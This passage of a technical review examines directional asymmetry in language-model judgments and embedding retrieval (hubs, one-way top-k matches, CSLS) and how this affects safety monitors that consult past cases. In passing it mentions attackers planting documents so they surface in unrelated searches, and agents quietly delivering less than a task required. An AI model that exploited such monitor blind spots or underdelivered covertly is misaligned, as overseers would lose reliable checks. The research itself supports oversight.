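Here c(P, H) is the probability that the model gives to "contradiction" when P is the premise and H the hypothesis. The penalty is zero when c(P, H) and c(H, P) are equal, and log 3, or about 1.1, when they are 0.9 and 0.3. Computing it doesn't require knowing whether the sentences contradict each other. The penalty greatly reduced the inconsistency without lowering accuracy. A model trained with the penalty on 1 percent of the labeled examples was much more consistent than an ordinary model trained on all of them, so training on correct labels alone does not make a model treat contradiction as symmetric.

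More recent models still make such mistakes, though apparently less often. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) took sentences from the abstracts of a mathematics journal and wrote entailed, contradictory and neutral hypotheses for them. In one contradictory pair, one sentence says a problem "is considered" and the other says it "is not discussed". When the researchers swapped the sentences in the contradictory pairs, the models judged 49 of 495 to be contradictions in only one direction. The paper describes the 495 as five times 93 pairs, which is 465, but the rate is about one in ten either way.

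Some of these failures may have causes other than direction. The team ran each test once, so a model might have changed its answer on a second try without any swap. A script extracted the labels by counting keywords in the first sentence of each reply, which could misread an answer. Simple slips seem rare, since the models failed to label a sentence as entailing itself in only 3 of 2,312 cases, but that question is much easier. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

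This error rate is a useful baseline for a test of similarity. If a model changes its verdict on one in ten contradictions when the sentences are swapped, the same rate for "is similar to" would be no reason to think that similarity has a direction.

### Learning which relations are symmetric

A model could judge individual sentences well and still not distinguish relations that work both ways from those that don't. Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, tested this with 400,000 examples from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In each example, the premise states a fact and the hypothesis swaps the two names. The hypothesis follows if the premise says that one country borders another, but contradicts the premise if it says that Nibong LRT Station is part of LRT Singapore. Yuan and Vlachos call relations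 like "part of" antisymmetric.

RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 encoder, scored 48.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A version further trained on natural language inference scored 51.2 percent. When the researchers replaced the names with database codes, so that knowing the places could not help, the two models scored 49.7 and 56.7 percent, respectively.

Further training fixed this almost at once. The researchers needed a measure of distance that can differ between directions, which plain cosine similarity cannot do, so they used

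d(p, h) = 1 − cos(h, p ∘ l)

where p and h are the embeddings of the premise and hypothesis, l is a list of numbers that stands for a label such as "entails", and ∘ means multiplying two lists number by number. Suppose p = (1, 2), h = (2, 1) and l = (2, 1). Then p ∘ l is (2, 2), its cosine with h is about 0.95, and the distance is 0.05. If the sentences trade places, h ∘ l is (4, 1), its cosine with p is about 0.65, and the distance is 0.35.

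With this measure and only 48 training examples, the encoder reached 100 percent, with names or with codes. But the data contain only 14 relations and the answer depends on the relation alone, so the encoder could succeed by learning which of the 14 are symmetric. The poor scores before training are also limited evidence, because Yuan and Vlachos finished the work in December 2023 and tested the embeddings of fairly small encoders, not the answers of large chat models. The result is most relevant to embedding-based search, where it suggests that a standard encoder may not represent whether a relation holds both ways unless someone trains it to.

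### Stored facts and access to them

When a model answers in one direction and fails in the other, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be unable to use it in that direction. In 2023 research on the reversal curse, Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce A when given B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns "The capital of France is Paris" and may then answer "What is the capital of France?" but fail on "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

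The usual explanation is that most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it. The sentence about France therefore trains a model to produce "Paris" after "France", but not "France" after "Paris". The failure concerns facts that a model has to recall from training. If the prompt contains the fact, strong models can often reverse it.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the meaning of a relation from word order. They trained small models from scratch on invented people linked by inverse relations, such as father and son, and symmetric ones, such as friend. With enough varied examples, the models learned the logic of these relations and applied it to names they had never seen. Given "A is the father of B", they completed "B is the son of" correctly 95 percent of the time, and they did slightly better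 on symmetric relations. When the same number of training examples used one set of phrasings for each family instead of ten, the score for inverse relations was 13.5 percent.

Yet the same kind of model did much worse when a question reversed the order of the names in the training text. After training on "A is the father of B", it could answer "who is the son of A?" even though it had never read that B is A's son. It could do this because the question still leads from A to B. It had trouble with questions that lead from B to A. So a model can learn that a relation is symmetric and still recall a fact reliably in only one direction.

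The best evidence on frontier models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the source text, here the club, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one, the band. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the missing item and asked for the rest. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored between 95 and 98 percent of the facts.

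Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when asked direct questions and 74 percent when asked reverse ones. But when the models only had to pick the answer from a list, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Reasoning before answering helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble accessing it.

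The check for stored facts itself runs in the direct direction, so it could select facts that favor direct questions. That can't account for the whole gap in GPT-5, because the check excluded at most 5 percent of the facts. Multiple choice is a more serious problem, because when Oasis is among the options, a model can answer the direct question of where Oasis first played. It could then identify the right option without having stored anything that leads from the club to the band. Reasoning may help for the same reason, since a model can list several bands and check each one. The results show that current models can often get around the reversal curse, but they don't prove that the models store the facts in both directions.

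Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internals of smaller models and found signs that the two directions are separate. They compared ordinary training with methods that hide words and make the model restore them. In one data set of sentences about fictional celebrities, Gemma 3 4B recalled almost none of the facts in reverse after ordinary training, but 45.0 percent after training with hidden words. BERT, which always learns by restoring hidden words, recalled 86.4 percent. When the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so the models never had to produce it, both scores fell to zero.

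They then compared the numbers that the models compute while recalling a fact and its reverse. If a model stored each fact once, for use in either direction, these two sets of numbers should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts, but for Gemma it could not tell them from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the models had learned a separate entry for the reverse direction. However, the classifier could detect only simple patterns and the distance comparison used only 20 facts, so a more complex link may exist. Nobody has shown the same for frontier models.

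At first sight, Jeon and colleagues' theory seems to conflict with this finding. They study masked diffusion models, which learn by restoring hidden words in any position and suffer less from the reversal curse. In a simplified version with one layer, the support that a visible word B gives to A as the hidden word is

support = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of the words' positions. It is multiplied by α, the model's attention weight on B, which varies with position. If Y(A, B) is 5 and α is 0.6 in "A is B" but 0.4 in "B is A", the support for A is 3 in the first sentence and 2 in the second. Because both sentences share Y(A, B), training on the first word order also helps with the second.

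Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are different numbers, one for recalling France from Paris and the other for recalling Paris from France. Each direction of recall has its own entry, even though the two word orders share one, so the theory is compatible with the two directions being stored separately. Similarity judgments involve a similar distinction between position and role, since changing which word comes first is not the same as changing which one the model has to produce.

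An LLM judge with two records in its prompt doesn't have to produce either one from memory, so its task is more like multiple choice than recall. The reversal curse is therefore a poor reason to expect it to judge "the run is like the leak" and "the leak is like the run" differently. The curse would matter more if an overseer described a type of incident and asked a model to name past cases from memory.

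### Separating role, position and chance

None of these experiments shows whether current models have a directional asymmetry in their judgments of similarity. A test that could do so would vary separately which item is the subject and which one the model reads first. Suppose a model rates the similarity of a new run and an old leak from 0 to 10. The tester shows both records, then asks the question, and uses all four combinations:

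| Shown first | "How similar is the run to the leak?" | "How similar is the leak to the run?" |
|---|---|---|
| The run | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| The leak | 6.2 | 5.4 |

The effect of role is the difference between the column averages, 6.6 − 6.0 = 0.6. The effect of position is the difference between the row averages, 6.8 − 5.8 = 1.0. In a swap test that always shows the subject first, the scores are 7.0 and 5.4, and the gap of 1.6 is the sum of the two effects. If the referent always came first, the scores would be 6.2 and 6.6, and the asymmetry would appear to run the other way. The question also names one record before the other, so a careful tester would add wordings such as "Taking the leak as the standard, how similar is the run to it?"

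Repeating each prompt shows how much of the variation is chance. Feng and colleagues measured this chance variation together with position bias. Suppose a judge answers "yes" 70 percent of the time, whichever record is the subject. Two independent answers will then differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the judge has no asymmetry. The tester can measure this baseline by asking the identical question twice. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a shift in the probability of "yes" from 51 to 49 percent would then look like a complete reversal. Where a model's developer makes the probabilities of its possible answers available, averaging the answers weighted by those probabilities avoids this. Han and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 that way.

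The number of repeats depends on how small an effect the tester wants to detect. If single ratings typically vary by about 1 point and the tester runs each of the four prompts 100 times, the standard error of the role effect is 1/√100, or 0.1 points. A true effect of 0.6 would be easy to detect. These repeats give a precise answer for only one pair of records, so the tester also needs many pairs. The tester has to measure the effect of position separately for each pair, because it varied so much from one profession to another in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

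The tester can then use the role effects to apply the additivity test. Suppose the role effect is 0.6 for the run and the leak, and −0.2 for the leak and a third record. If item biases were the only cause, the role effect for the run and the third record would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If each measured effect has a standard error of 0.1, the difference between the measured and predicted values has a standard error of about 0.17. A measured value of −0.3 would be too far from 0.4 to attribute to chance, so item biases could not be the whole explanation.

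Twelve records make 66 pairs. An account based on item biases has only 11 free parameters to fit the 66 role effects, so the data can contradict it in 55 independent ways. Running four prompts per pair 100 times each takes 26,400 ratings, not many more than Feng and colleagues collected from each judge.

The tester should also include questions where the correct role effect is zero, such as whether one record contradicts the other. If the effect is as large for "contradicts" as for "is similar to", it probably comes from the wording or the judging.

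*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses part of this design to study political bias, and its results show why such controls matter. It swaps the roles of two countries in hypothetical conflicts, has a judge decide which country a model treated more favorably, and averages the verdicts over both presentation orders. One country came out ahead in 69 percent of the main comparisons, but also in 54 percent of the control comparisons, some of which involved invented countries.

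## How a symmetric score still produces one-way retrieval

Cosine similarity gives the same score in both directions, but top-k retrieval can still be one-way.

Suppose items A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 2 and 3, and each retrieves its single nearest neighbor. A retrieves B, which is 2 units away, but B retrieves C, which is only 1 unit away. C also retrieves B, so no item retrieves A, even though the distance between A and B is the same in both directions.

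The direction depends on what else is in the collection. Without C, A and B would retrieve each other. To see the general rule, let τ(a) be the score of a's kth-best match. Ignoring ties:

- a retrieves b if s(a, b) ≥ τ(a)
- b retrieves a if s(a, b) ≥ τ(b)

The score is the same in both lines, but each item has its own cutoff. In the example, A retrieves anything within 2 units, and B retrieves only items within 1. If a retrieves b but b does not retrieve a, then b has the stricter cutoff. One-way retrieval therefore runs from an item in a sparser neighborhood to an item in a denser one, and it cannot form a cycle.

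This has the structure of Holman's model, which adds a bias for each item to a symmetric core. Here the bias reflects density, much as Krumhansl proposed for human judgments. But whether one case is evidence about another, or binds it, does not depend on how many similar cases are stored, so there is no reason to expect the one-way matches of a top-k search to run in the direction that relevance should.

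### Counting how often each item appears

The standard measure of the imbalance is the k-occurrence, N_k(x), the number of queries that have x among their k nearest items. In the example, N_1 is 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The counts always add up to the number of queries times k, so every extra appearance of one item leaves one fewer for the others. A hub is an item with an unusually high count.

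Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, follow earlier work in summarizing the counts by their skewness:

skewness = (1/n) × Σ [(N_k(x) − μ)/σ]³

Here n is the number of stored items, μ is the average count and σ is the standard deviation. Cubing makes a few large counts dominate the total. If five queries each retrieve one of five items and the counts are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, the skewness is 0. If all five retrieve the same item, the counts are 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the skewness is 1.5. Larger collections can reach much higher values, so skewness is best for comparing search methods on the same collection.

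### Why central items become hubs

Hubs are common in high-dimensional data, where each item is a list of hundreds of numbers, partly because of how distances behave there. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, shows that the average distance between random lists of m numbers grows with the square root of m, while the spread around that average stays about the same. The average grows because a squared distance is a sum of m squared differences.

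If each item is a list of m numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the distance between two items averages about √(2m), with a standard deviation of about 1. For m = 300, the average is about 24.5. When Nielsen and colleagues drew 10,000 such distances, most were around 25 and none was below 20, so even an item's nearest neighbor is far away.

An item near the center then has an advantage in every query. If an item lies at distance r from the center, its average squared distance to the others is r² + m, where m is the average r² across all items. A typical item has r² = 300, so it is about √600, or 24.5, from the others. That distance falls to about 23.5 for an item whose r² is two standard deviations lower, at 251, and rises to about 25.5 for one whose r² is two standard deviations higher, at 349.

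A difference of one unit can matter a lot because retrieval selects only the closest items. Suppose distances follow a bell curve and an item has to be 3 standard deviations closer than average to make a query's list. A typical item does so for 0.13 percent of queries. A central item, whose average distance is 1 standard deviation shorter, needs only 2 more and makes the list for 2.3 percent. An outlying item, whose average distance is 1 standard deviation longer, needs 4 and makes the list for 0.003 percent. Over 10,000 queries, the typical item is expected to appear about 13 times, the central item 228 times and the outlying item 0.3 times. The central item is therefore a hub, and the outlying item will probably never appear.

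In three dimensions, an outlying item can still have close neighbors that retrieve it, but in 300 dimensions it has none, so nothing offsets the disadvantage of being an outlier.

Cosine similarity should prevent this, because it treats every embedding as if it had length 1, which puts all items at the same distance from the origin. It largely does so with random data. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that skewness rises from −0.10 to 2.32 to 11.62 as the dimension of bell-curve data increases, but only from 0.05 to 0.27 to 0.37 when every item is scaled to length 1. *Down with the Hierarchy* (Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman, 2025) counted how often a search program visited each stored item while looking for an answer, and also found no dramatic skew under cosine similarity, even with 1,536 numbers per item.

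Trained embeddings are less evenly spread than random data. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, an item's average cosine with the whole collection is x · ȳ, where x is the item's embedding and ȳ is the average of all the embeddings. If the embeddings point in all directions equally, ȳ is zero and no item has an advantage. If ȳ has length 0.7, an item whose cosine with ȳ is 0.8 has an average cosine of 0.56 with the collection, while an item whose cosine with ȳ is 0.6 averages 0.42.

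Real encoders' query embeddings tend to point in a common direction. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) compared the average query embedding for each topic with the average for all queries. The mean cosine between them ranged from 0.47 to 0.96 across five encoders.

Crowding can also hide an item that is not far from the center. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, consider a query about a niche topic next to a popular one, such as film noir next to crime films. If documents from the popular topic are positioned randomly, and on average λ of them lie closer to the query than the right answer does, a search that returns one item finds the right answer with probability e^(−λ). A search that returns three items finds it if at most two of those documents are closer, which has a 42 percent chance when λ is 3 but a 0.3 percent chance when λ is 10.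 The distance between the query and the right answer is the same in both cases. This theoretical result assumes random positions, but documents on popular topics do tend to outnumber the rest.

### How many items a search never returns

In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) measured hubs on 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a standard collection of web passages, with 6,980 queries and k = 10. They compared ways of pooling. An encoder computes a list of numbers for each piece of a text, and pooling combines these lists into one embedding.

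| Model and pooling method | Skewness | Passages never retrieved | Average count for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyTE-FH, using only a marker at the start of the text | 141.4 | 97.45% | 27.4 |
| EucBERT, averaging all the pieces | 71.3 | 74.30% | 2.7 |
| HyTE-FH, giving more weight to pieces far from the center | 17.0 | 61.60% | 1.8 |

The researchers' own model, HyTE-FH, works in hyperbolic space, a curved space with much more room away from the center. They trained EucBERT, an ordinary counterpart, for comparison.

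The queries produce only 69,800 results in total, so at least 30.2 percent of the passages must go unretrieved under any method. Picking passages at random would leave about 50 percent unretrieved. The best design leaves about 12 percentage points more unretrieved than random choice, and EucBERT about 24 more. Not every unretrieved passage is a loss, since many may answer none of the 6,980 questions.

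The 97.45 percent figure comes from one poor pooling method in one experimental model. That version also scored lower on a general embedding benchmark, with 49.33 points against 56.41 for the version with outward weighting. The figure illustrates how badly a design can fail and doesn't measure how much embedding search usually misses. The difference between the other two rows can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the models also differ in their geometry.

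Few studies report directly comparable figures for widely used text encoders, but several report similar ones. Pathak and Sharma used bge-large, a popular open encoder, on 100,000 documents about finance, medicine and science. They took the 1,000 documents with the highest counts and checked them against 5,571 test queries, some of which were averages of topic clusters. The median document in this group would reach the top ten for about 6 of these queries, and one at the group's 99th percentile for about 16. The average over all documents is 0.56, and chance would give the top 1 percent about 3 each. So bge-large produces more hubs on this collection than chance would, but they are mild.

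A much smaller test, *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), examined terms for piano performances. With BGE embeddings, the skewness was between 1.76 and 1.97, and 32 to 43 percent of the places in the result lists would have had to go to other terms for every term to appear equally often.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for the opposite of hubs, items that a search misses even when they are relevant. They took Wikipedia topics as targets and used other topics linked to them as queries, so a query about Romanesque architecture should find a church in that style. Each search ranked the target among 799 topics with no link to the query, and they counted how often the target came in the top 50. With Contriever, a common open encoder, this happened about 11 percent of the time on average, compared with 6 percent for random ranking. Some of the links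 are loose, so not every miss is an error. But the misses were systematic, since for eight encoders, including models from the BGE, Qwen3 and Jina families, a simple program could predict a topic's hit rate from its embedding alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78.

*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested text encoders including OpenAI's and Google's, and similarly found that the shape of a document's neighborhood helps predict whether searches return it often. The problem also affects images. In the least affected image collection in *GICDM* (2026), 10 percent of the images were never among the five nearest neighbors of any other image, compared with less than 1 percent if neighbors were chosen at random.

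There is some reason to doubt Madhu and colleagues' report that GTE, another widely used encoder, returned the same generic passages for every question about a television manual. In their own results, the answers based on GTE's searches of that manual scored 0.686 out of 1 for relevance, which would be surprising if the search had ignored the questions.

### Scores that are directional by design

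Separate encoders and role labels can make the score itself directional. Pathak and Sharma used a simple label, putting an instruction before each query but not before the documents.

Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, tried a subtler change. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings. They divided by only one of them:

- Query scaled to length 1: score = |d| × cos(q, d)
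- Document scaled to length 1: score = |q| × cos(q, d)

Suppose vector a has length 1, vector b has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.6. If only the query is scaled to unit length, b scores 1.2 in a search from a, and a scores 0.6 in a search from b.

The researchers trained encoders with each score and tested them on BEIR, a set of searches covering many subjects, and BRIGHT, a set that requires more reasoning. Results run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten.

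| Encoder and test | Cosine | Dot product | Only query scaled | Only document scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| RetroMAE, BRIGHT | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, BEIR | 44.8 | 13.4 | 21.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, BRIGHT | 11.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.5 |

The largest gain over cosine is Contriever's on BRIGHT, from 7.4 to 12.7, or 72 percent. But the plain dot product, which is symmetric, already reaches 12.5. Most of the gain comes from keeping the length of the document's vector, and making the score directional adds only 0.2 points.

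Of the two embeddings' lengths, only the document's can affect a ranking, because the query's multiplies every score in a search by the same amount. Scaling only the query to unit length therefore ranks documents exactly as the dot product does, and scaling only the document ranks them exactly as cosine does. Any remaining difference between the versions comes from training, in which longer query embeddings have more influence on what the encoder learns.

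Keeping the length of the document's embedding also gives documents another way to become hubs, because a longer embedding raises a document's score for every query that points even roughly in the same direction. This is useful if relevant documents tend to have longer embeddings. For Contriever and RetroMAE, the method helped more on test sets where relevant documents had longer embeddings than irrelevant ones. The small Qwen3 model had no earlier training in search and did not learn this connection, and its BEIR score fell from 44.8 to 21.1.

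Feng and Watanabe predict that a directional score should help when a task does not treat the two texts as interchangeable, such as finding a document that answers a question. Cosine is the better choice for judging how similar two sentences are, because the sentences are interchangeable in that task.

### Requiring mutual neighbors

The most direct remedy for one-way retrieval is to keep a match only if each item retrieves the other. *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search* (Taboada, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes MILA, a program that uses this rule to match terms between medical vocabularies. MILA retrieves up to five candidates for each label of a term, in both directions, and drops those with a cosine below 0.75. If two terms are each other's best match, it accepts the pair immediately. If they are on each other's lists but are not both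 the best match, it uses a language model to decide whether they mean the same thing.

In one example, MILA looks for the equivalent of "clear cell sarcoma of soft tissue". The closest candidate is a kidney cancer, with a similarity of 0.956, because a synonym of the search term is "clear cell sarcoma - not kidney" and the embedding does not capture the "not". The kidney cancer has a better match of its own, so MILA does not accept the pair automatically but passes it to the language model, which rejects it. The model then correctly confirms the next candidate, "clear cell sarcoma". This takes two calls to the model instead of the five needed to check every candidate. MILA had the best overall accuracy in five of seven matching tasks that allowed no training examples.

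The rule suits this task because equivalence is symmetric, so a one-way match is a sign of error. Relevance need not be symmetric, so the same rule would discard useful matches along with bad ones. Unusual items are also the most likely to lose matches. In the example on the line, A has no mutual neighbor, so an overseer whose new case was in A's position would get no results. The program also has to search backward from every candidate, or store neighbor lists for the whole collection and update them as it grows.

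### Correcting the score for hubs

A gentler remedy lowers the scores of items that are close to many queries. In cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, the corrected score for query t and item i is

CSLS(t, i) = 2S(t, i) − m(t) − m(i)

Here S(t, i) is the original similarity, m(t) is the query's average similarity to its k nearest items, and m(i) is the item's average similarity to its k nearest queries.

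Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.80 to a hub and 0.76 to a more specific item. The query's own average is 0.70, the hub's is 0.78 and the specific item's is 0.66. The corrected scores are then:

- Hub: 1.60 − 0.70 − 0.78 = 0.12
- Specific item: 1.52 − 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.16

The specific item moves ahead. The query's average is the same in both lines, so only the item's average can change the ranking.

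In *MINER*, Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026) used CSLS to search for images without having to retrain the encoder. Their results were nearly the same with k = 5, 10 or 20, but with k = 1 the right image came first in about 1 percentage point fewer searches.

When every item can be both query and result, the CSLS-corrected score is still symmetric, but choosing the top k can make retrieval one-way. For the points on the line, with similarity equal to minus the distance and k = 1, the corrected scores are −1 for A and B, 0 for B and C, and −3 for A and C. A still retrieves B, B still retrieves C, and nothing retrieves A.

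The main drawback is that someone has to know what the queries look like. Alquwayfili and colleagues computed the averages from all the test queries at once, but a working system receives queries one at a time, so it has to estimate m(i) from a bank of sample queries. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, found that two related corrections made results worse when the bank was a poor match for the stored items. They reduced the problem by adding a second bank, of sample items, which someone also has to collect and keep up to date.

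### When a hub deserves its place

These corrections penalize any item that is close to many queries, whether or not it belongs in their results. A rule that confidential files must never leave the company might be relevant to hundreds of cases, and lowering its score would then be a mistake.

Nielsen and colleagues give an example of harmless hubs. A language model predicts the next word by comparing the text so far with every entry in its vocabulary, much as a search does. Entries such as "the" and the comma are among the ten most likely for a huge number of texts because they are common. When one model, Pythia, gave a hub as its top prediction, it was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other entries. Removing such hubs would make the predictions worse.

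In document search, though, broad content does not seem to make a document a hub. Pathak and Sharma collected 1,500 definitions and overviews, which might be expected to match many queries, and found them no more hub-like than random documents. They were testing a filter meant to stop attackers from planting documents that turn up in unrelated searches. The filter flagged about 1 percent of the overviews and 86 percent of the natural hubs. The number of queries that retrieve a document is therefore not enough to tell a natural hub from a planted one, or to tell whether a hub answers those queries.

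Reviewers can answer that question for stored cases with the comparison that Nielsen and colleagues made for words. They could take 50 searches that returned the suspected hub and judge how often it helped, then do the same for other items at similar ranks. If the hub helped in 40 of its 50 searches and the others in 30 of theirs, its high count is justified. If it helped in only 5, its position in the embedding space is the more likely reason for the count, and a correction such as CSLS is worth applying.

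## What direction does to monitors that look up past cases

Hubs and one-way matches matter to an overseer only if retrieved cases affect the verdict. Experiments with several working systems show that these cases usually affect the verdict but don't always improve it.

### From stored cases to a verdict

A designer first has to decide which cases to keep. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo and colleagues have a language model label each recorded run of an agent with its scenario, type of risk and behavior. A clustering program sorts the runs into groups, about one group for every ten runs, and keeps only the run closest to the center of each group. The language model then reads each kept run with its human verdict, safe or unsafe, and writes reasoning that leads to that verdict. For each new run, the program retrieves eight of the stored cases, reorders them and gives the judge the best three.

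The *Workerville* judge follows the same plan but uses more human work. Luo and colleagues keep a separate bank for each of three harms: 241 cases for unauthorized disclosure, 238 for destructive operations, and 477 for production deviation, in which an agent quietly delivers less than the task required. Each bank contains both safe and unsafe runs. Three experts read every selected run in full, labeled it independently, and agreed on a verdict and a written reason. For a new run, the judge gets the three nearest cases by cosine similarity from the relevant harm's bank, with no reordering.

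*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an image filter that a company can set up with its own policies and as few as 16 labeled images for each policy. A model writes a caption for each labeled image, decides whether the image breaks a policy, and gives a reason. If the verdict is wrong, the model criticizes its caption, rewrites it and tries again. The program stores the case only if the verdict is eventually correct. For a new image, the program looks up the most similar stored case and adds that case's policy and reason to the prompt.

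*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system that classifies posts without a judge. It sorts posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu into four levels of risk, according to how much they set men and women against each other. A trained model first reduces the post to a few suspicious passages, quoted word for word, plus its main claim, topic and style of expression. The program embeds this summary and retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 stored cases. Each retrieved case that is close enough counts as a vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. If none is close enough, the post goes to a human moderator.

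Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured what precedents add to two existing models, Jev and Laya, which take ordinary text as input but return only a choice, a probability or a score. In the main comparison, a model receives a comment and the full list of rules, with or without the five most similar past comments and the decisions on them.

### What the precedents added

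Recall is the share of violations that a system catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For Jev and Laya, the score is the share of comments that the model matches to the right rule or correctly labels as breaking none.

| Model and task | Score | Without precedents | With similar precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
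| Gemini 2.0 Flash with *AgentAuditor*, agent runs | F1 | 82.3 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4o, images | F1 | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, images | F1 | 56.9 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA, images | F1 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5, Xiaohongshu posts | Average recall | 49.8 | 64.9 |
| Jev, six large Reddit communities | Right rule | 52.7 | 65.1 |
| Jev, Reddit test set | Right rule | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| Jev, Facebook hate-speech policy | Right rule | 29.4 | 51.6 |
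| Laya, six large Reddit communities | Right rule | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Laya, Reddit test set | Right rule | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Laya, Facebook hate-speech policy | Right rule | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Qwen3.5 was a comparison model in the CaseLaw experiments. CaseLaw itself cannot run without precedents, and its average recall was 83.9 percent.

In the six Reddit communities, precedents reduced Jev's misses with almost no increase in false alarms. Jev named the right rule for 62.3 percent of violations with precedents, up from 37.1 percent without them, while the share of harmless comments it cleared fell from 68.3 to 67.8 percent.

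Precedents improved results on images partly because the retrieved case pointed the model to one of the eleven policies. Without precedents, the model had to consider all eleven at once. When Yang and colleagues tested one policy at a time, precedents raised GPT-4o's F1 by 5.9 points instead of 14.2, and LLaVA's by 1.5 instead of 6.1.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the choice of cases shown to the *AgentAuditor* judge matters. They replaced the three nearest cases with three random ones, and then with the whole bank. The precision figures here are calculated from their reported F1 and recall.

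| Cases in the prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| Three at random | 92.7 | 78.6 | 85.1 |
| All stored cases | 84.9 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| Three nearest | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 |

With random cases, the judge caught more of the unsafe runs, but a larger share of its flags were false alarms. Only the nearest cases reduced both missed unsafe runs and false alarms. A monitor that retrieves poorly matched cases can therefore perform worse than one that retrieves none.

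Laya shows the same danger. On OLID, a set of about 14,000 tweets, precedents made it call far more tweets offensive, and its accuracy fell from 74.5 to 52.9 percent. The chance that it would score a random offensive tweet higher than a random inoffensive one also fell, from 80.0 to 70.2 percent. With the same precedents, that chance rose for Jev from 78.9 to 81.6 percent.

The *Workerville* judge agreed with human experts on 98.0 percent of test runs for disclosure, 97.5 percent for destructive operations and 95.0 percent for production deviation. Luo and colleagues compared three language models as judges, but all three had the same precedents, so the figures do not measure how much the precedents help. The judge may also agree with experts less often on unfamiliar work. The researchers kept the test runs out of the stored cases, but each of the 210 tasks recurs under up to 16 conditions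 and with six models, so a test run could closely resemble a stored case.

These experiments show that the choice of precedents changes a monitor's misses and false alarms, but none of them compared a directional search with a symmetric one, so we can only infer how much of the change is due to direction. A tester could measure this by running the same monitor three times on the same new cases: once with the stored cases that each new case retrieves, once with the stored cases that would retrieve it, and once with only the mutual matches.

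### Thresholds that belong to the stored case

In CaseLaw, each stored case has its own standard for what is close enough. Stored case i votes on a new post x if it is among the 16 nearest and

cos(x, i) ≥ τ(i)

where τ(i) is the threshold of case i. Before a case enters the library, Lu and colleagues try different thresholds on a separate set of posts and pick one that balances the violations caught against the safe posts wrongly flagged. Cases in which the hostility is only implied get higher thresholds, because looser matching would flag too many safe posts.

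Suppose P has a threshold of 0.75, Q has a threshold of 0.85, and their cosine similarity is 0.80. If P is in the library and Q is the new post, P can vote on Q, because 0.80 is above 0.75. If Q is in the library and P is the new post, Q cannot vote on P, because 0.80 is below 0.85. The similarity is the same in both cases, so the direction comes entirely from the thresholds.

The thresholds in CaseLaw belong to the stored cases and reflect how reliable each case's votes are, whereas the cutoff in top-k retrieval depends on how crowded the searching case's neighborhood is. CaseLaw's approach is closer to the direction relevance ought to have, because it limits how widely a past decision applies according to how well that decision has predicted others.

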